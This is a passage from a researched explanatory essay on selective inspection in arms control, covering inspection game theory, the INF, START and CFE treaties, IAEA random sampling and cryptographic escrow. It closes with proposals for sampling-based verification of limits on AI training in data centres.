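With 20 periods and six inspections this is about −0.45, and with 13 inspections it is about −0.03. If catching a violation scores 0 instead of 1, because the violator loses only the chance to cheat, the inspector should make every choice of periods equally likely. The violation then has a 1 − k/n chance of succeeding, or 70 percent for six inspections in 20 periods, the same as the chance of hiding missiles in one zone out of 20 when a lottery opens six. The lottery is therefore the right method unless detection carries a further penalty, in which case inspectors gain by holding some inspections back.

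Unlike Dresher's periods, a zone stays open after inspectors enter it, so they never use up an inspection completely. But if the draw takes place on a fixed date each year, a government knows after each draw that its closed zones are safe from inspection for twelve months. Inspectors could remove that safe period by keeping one choice in reserve and using it without warning.

The Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler revised the inspection game in 1966. Von Stengel credits him with the idea that catching a violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the agreement has failed. Maschler also let the inspector announce a random schedule in advance and stick to it, giving the odds of an inspection in each period but not revealing which period the inspector will choose.

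This example uses the two-period game again, with a caught violation counting half as much against the inspector as a missed one. Without an announcement, the other side violates in the first period two times in three, and the inspector's average score is −2/3. If the inspector announces that it will inspect in the first period with a probability just above 1/3, the other side does slightly better by waiting, so it waits. It then violates only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens about one time in three. The inspector's average score improves to about −1/3, and the chance of no violation rises from 2/9 to about 2/3.

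The inspector must be unable to back out. Once the other side is waiting, the inspector would prefer to save the inspection for the second period, and the other side knows it. A public lottery solves this problem because nobody can change the odds afterwards. This is a good reason to draw zones by lot in public, separate from the argument about decoys.

Von Stengel himself allowed for several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material that together would be enough for a bomb. He showed that the inspector's best schedule stays the same however many violations the other side plans, provided that the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. This is useful because an inspector usually can't tell what happened in periods without an inspection. The survey *Inspection games in arms control* reports that other theorists brought in the statistics of measurement error,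 which inspectors need when they check a country's accounts of its nuclear material.

### Field tests

Inspectors could use game theory to plan their visits, but not to work out how likely a team was to find a hidden missile. Foster's inspection study group, which had called for field tests, suspected that its own proposals were too demanding. Its report, published by the Office of the Historian, described the proposed methods as redundant when combined and often more thorough than a real inspection would require.

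The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department set up Project Cloud Gap to carry out the tests. The agency dates the project to 1962, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* dates it to 1963. The Defense Department had the people and equipment for realistic trials, and its bases were the kind of place inspectors would have to search. By the end of 1963 the project had produced an outline of field tests for general and complete disarmament. The agency was still promoting zones that year in its booklet *Progressive inspection for disarmament* (1963).

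After the test ban treaty, the agency expected a long series of separate, limited agreements and redirected its research towards them. In the summer of 1967, Cloud Gap's best-known trial, Field Test 34, examined how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled nuclear warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the test supported an American proposal to stop making fissile material for weapons. It therefore dealt with counting what a state destroys, which had always been the easier part of the problem. Congress then ended the Pentagon's part in the project through the defence budget for the 1968 fiscal year.

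Exercise First Look, which Britain and the United States ran in southern England from June to September 1968, came closer to inspecting a zone. A minister told Parliament that it was meant to test ways of checking an imaginary agreement to limit conventional land and air forces (Hansard, 1968). *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968), a report for the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, describes teams of two Americans with British drivers. They followed the movements of 30,000 British troops across 2,000 square miles, using cameras, binoculars, tape recorders and infrared detectors. The organisers invited the members of the Geneva committee to send observers, but of its five communist members only Czechoslovakia had formally accepted by 10 August.

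After seven weeks, the organisers' main conclusion was that a few observers with simple equipment, backed by analysts, could carry out the inspection. That was encouraging for anyone worried about the cost or intrusiveness of inspection. But if the Soviet Union had been divided into 20 zones, the average zone would have been more than 200 times as large as the area inspected. The army being watched also helped the inspectors, and large bodies of troops on the move are much easier to find than missiles in a bunker.

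## Selective inspection in later arms control, 1986–2026

In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed that foreign officers could inspect its troops in the field. Over the next five years it signed treaties that opened its missile bases, its army units and the gates of a missile factory to inspectors. Parts of the zonal plan reappeared in these treaties. The other side chose where to look, inspectors visited only some of the eligible places, and under the missile treaties the inspected state had to stop moving weapons out once it learned the choice. These similarities do not show that the negotiators borrowed from Sohn or from the US outline, since anyone with too few inspectors to check every place will probably end up taking a sample.

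### The Soviet change of position

Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, tried in *Verification* to explain both the old Soviet position on inspection and the new one. They thought it "only logical" that a weaker Soviet Union had kept inspectors out in the 1950s and 1960s, because inspectors might have gathered intelligence while nobody disarmed. After the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in strategic weapons around 1970, they wrote, the refusal was an "anachronism" that made others doubt Soviet sincerity.

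This fits what Khrushchev had seemed most anxious to hide in 1962, which was how few missiles he had. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had well over a thousand intercontinental missiles, and an inspector who counted them would have confirmed its strength. But parity can't explain the timing, because the Soviet Union kept refusing for about fifteen years after reaching it. Kokeyev and Androsov credit the new generation of leaders. On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power the year before, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. He offered on-site inspection and said he was ready to agree on any further checks.

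In September 1986, a European security conference in Stockholm agreed on inspections of military activities. At Reykjavik in October, Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection in principle for a treaty on medium-range missiles. By July 1987 his negotiators had agreed in principle to exchange data and let inspectors examine missile stocks, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

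Kokeyev and Androsov were defending a new policy and had reason to be hard on the old one. They also complained that some governments which had demanded inspection for years began asking for exemptions once Moscow agreed to it. They recalled that a Soviet draft of 1928 had proposed inspections wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating, in a decade when the American government refused foreign inspectors. Attitudes to inspection on both sides seem to have depended more on circumstances than on the age-old Russian dislike of it that Mayhew had described.

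### A full list of bases

Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It gave each side three years to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The process began with the disclosure of locations, which the zonal plan was meant to postpone. Each government handed over a list of all its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations, and had to update it every six months. Missiles had to be at a listed place or on a journey that their owner reported. In the first 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit every listed base and support site except the missile factories. START I, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two governments signed in 1991, also began with an exchange of coordinates and site diagrams.

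Because of satellites, this disclosure revealed much less than it once would have. Each side had been photographing the other's fixed bases for more than twenty years, and their agreements of the 1970s, SALT I and SALT II, had relied entirely on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. A government that disclosed a missile base's coordinates in 1987 was mostly confirming what its rival already knew. Both sides had also come to accept the photography as legitimate, and the INF Treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide things from them. Kokeyev and Androsov stress parity and politics, so the role of satellites in the Soviet decision is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one.

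Satellites also took over much of the search for undeclared sites. INF inspectors had no right to visit a place that had never been on the list, so only intelligence could find a secret base. Satellites were good at spotting large fixed installations but less reliable against the SS-20, the main Soviet missile covered by the treaty, because its crews could hide it and move it quickly.

By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Unlike the zonal plan, the INF Treaty could let inspection shrink over time, because inspectors had started with nearly all the declared sites and a few hidden SS-20s would have mattered little while both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The treaty also banned its missiles entirely, so finding even one after the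 first three years would have proved a violation.

New production needed a separate check. Workers at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. American monitors could therefore watch the factory's gates for up to 13 years, and Soviet monitors had the same right at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

### From naming a base to entering it

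The 1962 clause called for controls on undeclared movements during an inspection but set no deadlines, whereas the INF Treaty set them in hours. An American team had to give notice 16 hours before landing in the Soviet Union. Between four and 24 hours after landing, it named the base it wanted to inspect. The base then had one hour to stop removing missiles, launchers and related equipment, and the Soviet hosts had nine hours to get the team there.

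When the inspection team arrived, the escorts told it how many missiles and launchers were at the base and gave it a diagram of their locations. The inspectors then had 24 hours to check. They could guard the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

A base commander therefore had at most an hour to get rid of an illegal missile after learning that inspectors were coming to his base. But his government knew an inspection was coming at least 20 hours before the team named the base. A government with extra missiles at a single base could have driven them into the woods each time, up to 20 times a year. Satellites might have seen the missiles on the road, however, and each unreported trip would have been another violation.

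START I used nearly the same timetable, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*. The main difference was that inspectors might have to wait 24 hours to reach a base for missiles carried on trucks. Each side could make 15 inspections a year to check the other's declared figures, with no more than two at any one facility. An American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains that these 15 included visits to "suspect sites". Inspectors could request such visits only at facilities on an agreed list.

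Each side could make ten more inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles. After an exercise in which mobile launchers left their bases and scattered, inspectors could also choose up to 40 percent of the bases involved, at random, to check that every launcher had returned or that its owner could account for it.

Each mobile missile also carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could use to compare the missile with its record. A missile without a valid identifier was illegal even if it stood among legal ones.

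The treaties also addressed the charge that inspection was a cover for espionage by limiting inspectors to spaces that could hold what they were looking for. An INF inspector could not demand to enter a room too small for a missile. START I applied the same idea to containers and vehicles, with a threshold of 97 percent of the dimensions of the missile or missile stage. Measuring the space could settle most disputes about access, which the vaguer wording of 1962 would have left open to argument.

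### A sample of Europe's armies

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) came closest to the numerical side of the zonal plan. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. Among other limits, it allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft, so inspectors still had very large forces to check.

Under its *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), inspectors sampled from a list of military units and depots rather than choosing areas on a map. Finkelstein had suggested this kind of sampling in 1962. Each state declared its "objects of verification", mostly regiments, brigades, airfields and storage sites, and had to accept a number of inspections equal to a fixed percentage of them. A limited number of these could be challenge inspections, in which the inspecting state chose an area that might contain no declared unit. The table applies the quotas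 to a state that has 400 objects of verification and hosts no foreign troops.

| Period | Quota | Inspections | Challenge inspections among them, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 |
| Each of three years of reductions | 10% | 40 | 6 |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 |
| Each later year | 15% | 60 | 13 |

The sample was largest just after states declared their forces and again just after they finished reducing them. Negotiators evidently thought it most important to check the starting and final figures. If inspectors chose 80 of the 400 units at random and the state had lied about ten of them, they had about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If the state had lied about a single unit, the chance of visiting it was 20 percent.

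Challenge inspections let states inspect places that were not on any list, which the INF Treaty had not allowed. But each inspection could cover at most 65 square kilometres, so thirteen could cover at most 845 square kilometres, about 1/650 of the area of France. They were useful only to a government that already had a good idea where to look. The inspected state could also refuse. According to the section on *Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, a refused inspection did not count against the quota, and the team could name another area or a declared site.

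Teams gave 36 hours' notice of their arrival and named the first site only after they had landed. The inspecting state chose its own team, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted in 1962. The protocol prevented allies from using up each other's quotas with friendly visits by allowing a state to inspect a member of its own alliance no more than five times a year.

### Random samples of nuclear material

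The International Atomic Energy Agency uses random sampling in its safeguards inspections, which check whether states without nuclear weapons are diverting material from civilian plants. Each state reports its nuclear material, and operators keep an account of every container. Inspectors compare the accounts with the containers but rarely have time to measure every container.

For N similar containers, the agency's usual formula for the sample size is

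n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept. The other quantity, d, is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium the agency sets it at 8 kilograms.

Suppose a store holds 200 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and a thief has to empty eight of them. Inspectors must measure about 50 randomly chosen containers for a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft, or 17 for a 50 percent chance. A careful thief might instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers, which a crude instrument could miss. But inspectors then need to measure only six containers, if their instruments can detect that a tenth is missing. For this reason the agency uses several methods, checking many items quickly and a few very precisely.

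The method works because no single container holds enough material for a bomb. A government can hide all its illegal missiles in one zone, so d equals 1 and the method loses this advantage.

The agency also chooses some of its inspection times at random. Its standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, allows it to carry out some of its routine inspections without warning, on the principle of random sampling. This prevents an operator from putting borrowed material back in time for a scheduled visit.

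None of this helps with material or buildings that a state has never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while accepting regular inspections of its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to other buildings at nuclear sites and, in some circumstances, to places elsewhere. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They choose these visits selectively, and under the protocol the agency must not check everything mechanically.

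### A sealed declaration for North Korea

By the 1980s, the Soviet government had little to lose by listing bases that satellites had already found. North Korea's position was more like Khrushchev's. Under American plans, it would start by declaring the location and status of all its nuclear weapons and related sites. If the talks then failed, the United States would have a list of targets.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposed a way for North Korea to make its whole declaration at once but reveal it piece by piece. Glaser and Philippe had explored a similar idea for warhead stocks in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

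The method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from its hash, or find two texts with the same hash. A state can therefore publish the hash of a secret document and release the document years later, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed by hashing it again.

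Hashing the declaration as a single document would force the state to reveal all of it or none. The escrow therefore uses a tree of hashes. With four sites, the state first hashes the entry for each site to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then combines them in pairs:

A = H(h₁, h₂)

B = H(h₃, h₄)

R = H(A, B)

It publishes only R. To reveal site 4, it hands over the entry for that site together with h₃ and A. Inspectors hash the entry to get h₄, combine it with h₃ to get B, and combine B with A. If the result is R, they know the entry was in the original declaration, without having learned anything about the other three sites.

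Each entry includes a random number that the state keeps secret until it opens the entry. Without this number, an American analyst could guess the text of an entry, hash the guess and see whether the hashes matched. Each entry also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the state did not prepare the entry before receiving that number.

Philippe and colleagues then lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. This gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site. For every other point, the state commits to the statement that nothing is there. An entry can also have layers, so that the state first reveals that a storage site exists and later how many warheads it holds.

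In their example, North Korea first agrees to freeze production and to stop moving weapons between sites, which satellites could monitor. It then opens one entry at a time, and inspectors visit the site, compare it with the entry and tag what they find. The two governments can speed up or slow down the process as their relations change. North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known, but Philippe and colleagues note that American confidence would grow faster if the sites were chosen at random.

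Choosing sites at random would need an extra step, because a grid point drawn at random would contain a site only about once in a thousand draws. North Korea could also commit to a numbered list of its sites, though this would reveal how many it had.

The same tree could serve a zonal plan, because a state can open any group of points together, including all those in one zone. Suppose a state has sealed an entry stating that zone 7 holds 70 missiles at seven bases and nothing elsewhere. Three years later, after watching inspectors work in other zones, it wants to add a base they are likely to find, or remove one it has since emptied. Any change to the entry would change its hash and every hash above it, so the top hash would no longer match the one the state published at the start. The yearly declarations of the 1962 clause offered less protection against such changes. The escrow also keeps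 the totals for closed zones sealed, which would have answered Khrushchev's complaint about percentages and his fear for the rocket bases.

Forces move over the years, so Philippe and colleagues also allow for regular updates. The state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the one before, so it can report changes but can't deny or replace what it committed to earlier.

A sealed declaration can still be false. If North Korea has 150 sites and declares 140, it can open all 140 entries honestly and pass every inspection, while its sealed entries for the other ten locations falsely record that nothing is there. Each successful visit gives good evidence that the declared entries are accurate, but little evidence about whether any sites are missing.

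Philippe and colleagues deal with this by adding challenges. If the United States suspects a place, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can wait their turn to visit it. If it doesn't, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

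That argument depends on American intelligence suspecting the right place first, and on North Korea letting the inspectors in. In 1993 North Korea refused the International Atomic Energy Agency's request for a special inspection of two sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number of challenges would also need a limit, or the United States could ask about all 151,200 points and read the whole declaration.

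The cryptography must remain secure for as long as the entries need to stay secret. As of 2019, nobody had found a practical way to recover a text from its hash under the recommended functions, but researchers had produced two documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A state that could do this could prepare two versions of an entry and later choose which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions, one proposed by each side, so that the result is secure if either function is. Neither government would then have to trust the other's function.

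### The treaties in 2026

Most of the inspection rights in these treaties have ended. INF inspections stopped in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed for them. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

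START I expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two months later, VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide from a research centre in Vienna, described nuclear arms control as facing "significant and unprecedented challenges". Of these inspection systems, only the nuclear agency's safeguards are still working in late 2026.

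Some researchers have begun designing checks that need less access or no treaty at all. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that would let a state prove it was within a limit without revealing details of its warheads or admitting inspectors. The UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could limit its silo-based missiles on its own initiative. The state would publish a sealed declaration, a public source of random numbers would pick some silos, and the state would show the empty ones to satellites. This method suits silos much better than missiles on trucks, because silos stay where they are and are hard to build unnoticed.

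## Proposals for sampling inspection of AI data centres

Inspectors under the missile treaties spent most of their time counting objects, but counting chips would verify only part of an agreement on AI, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Satellite images can show that a missile silo is empty, but a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing, and an inspector who walks between the racks learns little more.

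### What inspectors would have to find out

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Governments could limit the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations. They could also limit how many chips anyone may hold outside supervised buildings, or ban particular kinds of work, such as training on data about biological weapons.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine all three kinds of limit in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until it can proceed safely. Their draft would ban most training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent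 in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who kept to the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. But the same chips would reach 10²² in about a week. An unsupervised owner could therefore carry out many of the medium-sized runs that the draft requires states to report, and inspectors at the monitored facilities would not detect them.

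Inspectors need to know different things to enforce each limit. For a limit on chips, they have to count them and check that there are no others. For a limit on training, they have to work out what the chips were doing weeks or months earlier. A ban on certain kinds of work is the most intrusive to enforce, because they have to examine code and data that developers guard closely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four tasks: confirming that a developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 20 percent chance of finding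 a hidden data centre, a careful government will build a hidden one.

### Shavit's random checks on chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for catching forbidden training runs by sampling. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The plan begins at the chip factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the chips as they left and record each one's owner in a directory.

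Each chip then keeps a record of its own work. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread its weights over many, and each chip holds a piece that changes with every step of training. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies its piece of the weights and computes a hash of the copy. The owner keeps the copy, and the hash goes either into memory that only this software can write to or to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the timing could load harmless weights just beforehand.

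Inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the directory. They check each serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip, then read the stored hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or have the chips sent to a neutral place so that the owner can keep foreign inspectors out of the building.

The developer must then account for every hash with a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and saved intermediate versions of the model. At first the developer hands over only hashes of these files. Later it loads the files into a "trusted cluster", a small group of isolated computers that both sides trust. Programs there rerun a few stretches of the training and check that each one ends close to the next saved version. If the transcript passes, other programs test whether the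 run broke any rules. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the model or the data.

This plan avoids one weakness of the missile inspections, which gave a government time to move illegal missiles before inspectors arrived. An owner who learns that inspectors have picked a chip can't undo what it has already done, and if the chip goes missing, the directory shows who has to account for it.

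To see how many chips inspectors must check, suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly carries out a run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Even at full speed it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of its stock. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have taken at least one by the end, so about 3.6 percent of the developer's chips carry evidence. The chance that s random checks all miss it is (1 − 0.036)ˢ. For a 90 percent chance of detection, this has to fall to 0.1:

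s = log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63

Inspectors would have to check 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year. The table gives Shavit's figures for this and other cases.

| Operations in the forbidden run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10²⁵ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

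These figures assume that the developer's run reaches at least twice the permitted size. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations have to set their target below the legal limit, which requires more checks.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so this looked manageable. Enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about ten times as many. Shavit's ten million chips was more than five times the world total in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so ten million is probably too low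 by now.

Shavit left several problems open. The most serious is that a developer might forge a transcript that fits the snapshot. Researchers had already defeated earlier checks of this kind, and a government might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Chips of this type also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish it from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. Many older chips also lack the security features that the logging needs.

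### Three hundred chips or nineteen buildings

Shavit's numbers are small for big runs because a big run leaves traces on thousands of chips. In general, if a share v of a large stock of chips shows signs of misuse, and inspectors always recognise the signs, they have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one chip after n random checks, where

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05

If 1 percent of the chips were used in a prohibited run, n is about 299. If 0.1 percent were, it is about 2,995. The size of the stock itself makes almost no difference, so 299 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000. The numbers in Shavit's table rise with the stock only because a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock.

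Sampling works much less well for buildings than for chips. If cheating is taking place at one of 20 data centres, inspectors need 19 random visits for a 95 percent chance of reaching it, just as they would with 20 zones. With a million chips, they get the same assurance by checking 299, or 0.03 percent. Nuclear inspectors have a similar advantage when they sample containers.

Whether inspectors draw data centres or individual chips at random therefore matters more than how many chips they check. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over the 20 data centres, and one centre misuses 10,000 of its 50,000. If inspectors choose six centres at random and check every chip inside, they examine 300,000 chips and have a 30 percent chance of finding the violation. If they draw 299 chips at random from the whole million, they have a 95 percent chance. The second method checks about a thousandth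 as many chips, but it draws about 15 from each centre, so all 20 must admit inspectors or send chips out from the start.

Inspectors will sometimes misjudge the chips they check. If they recognise only half of the misused chips, they need 598 checks instead of 299 to have a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that misuses 1 percent of its chips. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags a properly used chip 1 percent of the time, an honest developer has the same 95 percent chance of being accused at least once in 299 checks, so a single alarm would be very weak evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous results in steps, first asking for clarification and then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips.

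A small share of a large stock can also perform a lot of computation. In a stock of a million H100s, one in a thousand is 1,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. An agreement that sets its limit at that few operations needs the larger sample.

### Checking declared work without reading it

Shavit's plan relies on chips to report accurately on their owners, and Baker and colleagues doubt that they can. Some of the hardware exists, as leading chips offer "confidential computing", which is meant to let a program examine secret data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But a government that has the chips in its own buildings can take its time attacking them. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in technologies of this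 kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Their alternative is to attach separate devices to the machines. Some would record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and perhaps between individual chips. Others would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would compare the readings with the declared work and rerun random pieces of that work on secure computers. If the declared work made up only 80 percent of the operations the chips seemed to have performed, the developer would have to account for the rest.

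Such measurements are imprecise. An error of 1 percent across a million chips could hide the work of 10,000 of them, so Baker and colleagues think the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. The method also needs equipment that engineers still have to design or adapt. The best network recorders would require changes to the proprietary hardware that connects the chips. Sensors would be simpler, but high precision might require one on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

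The inspectors could come from the rival government or from a third party. Baker and colleagues expect states to worry less about a third party stealing their secrets, but point out that a third-party inspectorate would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. AI systems could also serve as auditors. They could follow up suspicious results as a human would, and the two sides could erase the systems' memories afterwards, but it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

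*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford, proposes recording everything and deciding later what to examine. In one version of the plan, devices in a data centre's network produce hashes of all the traffic, and the two governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. When the inspectors want to check a piece of work, the developer sends the original data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. If its hash matches the recorded one, the inspectors' secret tests run on the data, and only the verdict leaves the centre. The plan uses the same logic as the sealed declaration proposed for North Korea.

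Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small sites, training methods would improve quickly, and the agreement would cover even secret military systems. They concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Some of the devices outside the chips might take only several months to develop. The neutral data centre is harder to develop because it must hold both governments' secrets and withstand their best hackers. In *AI Verification*, an April 2026 article for the website Lawfare, Harack (2026) argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on hardware that still needs years of work.

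Harack and colleagues also considered armies that would refuse to reveal where their computers are. Both sides could inspect a set of chips, seal it in a shipping container with sensors inside, and let the owner take it anywhere. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it and that the chips were following the rules. Because the owner could keep its location secret, this arrangement would have appealed to Khrushchev. But a rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from the time its sensors detected it. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors as defences, and call the whole idea speculative.

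Engineers have begun to work on individual parts of an inspection system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a machine learning conference in Seoul, develops the idea of hashing traffic. The inspectors' equipment hashes and timestamps all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work produced that traffic. This would expose undeclared work on known chips, but others would still have to decide whether the declared work was legal.

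*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests the use of electrical measurements. Sensors recorded the current that an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, drew while it trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the experimenters had hidden training inside declared use of a finished model. An inspector would most need to recognise this kind of cheating, although a government with thousands of chips could put far more effort into disguising it.

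### Inspectors who stay

MIRI's draft mostly avoids sampling. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site. The developer would report all its code and data beforehand, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. Staff of the treaty organisation could ask for copies of the model at any point during training. The draft's main advantage over the plans from RAND and Oxford is that it needs little new hardware at first.

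Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information. It provides for supervised access and a log of who has looked at what, and inspectors may not take storage devices or data away. But they would still see much of what Shavit's trusted cluster was meant to hide, and an engineer could remember a good idea without recording it. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features in chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections.

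Most other proposals also rely on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections in six. Only three would have inspectors rerun declared work, the step that best confirms what a chip did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Random checks of stored records could cover the time between visits if the records are trustworthy.

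A ban on some kinds of research would be harder to verify, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that organisations with the necessary skills should declare themselves and accept full-time auditors. An AI system would also screen all their code and report only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would have to check that the screening happened every time and that nobody had tricked the system. They could do nothing about code that an organisation kept on a laptop and never submitted.

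### Data centres that nobody declared

All these methods start with a list of chips or buildings. For places not on any list, inspectors have to combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues rate the options using published research and 18 expert interviews, so their ratings are informed judgements rather than detection rates from trials.

Supply records are the most promising, because so few factories make the chips. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and ownership of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters sometimes ask buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a buyer had smuggled away 1 percent of its chips, a request for 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The paper describes return requests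 as novel and relatively invasive, and remote video inspections as relatively established.

Neither method will find a chip that never entered the records. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, before anyone had set up such a directory. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police track down this existing stock. The records also have to be almost complete. If they missed 0.1 percent of 4 million chips, 4,000 would be unaccounted for, and 4,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days.

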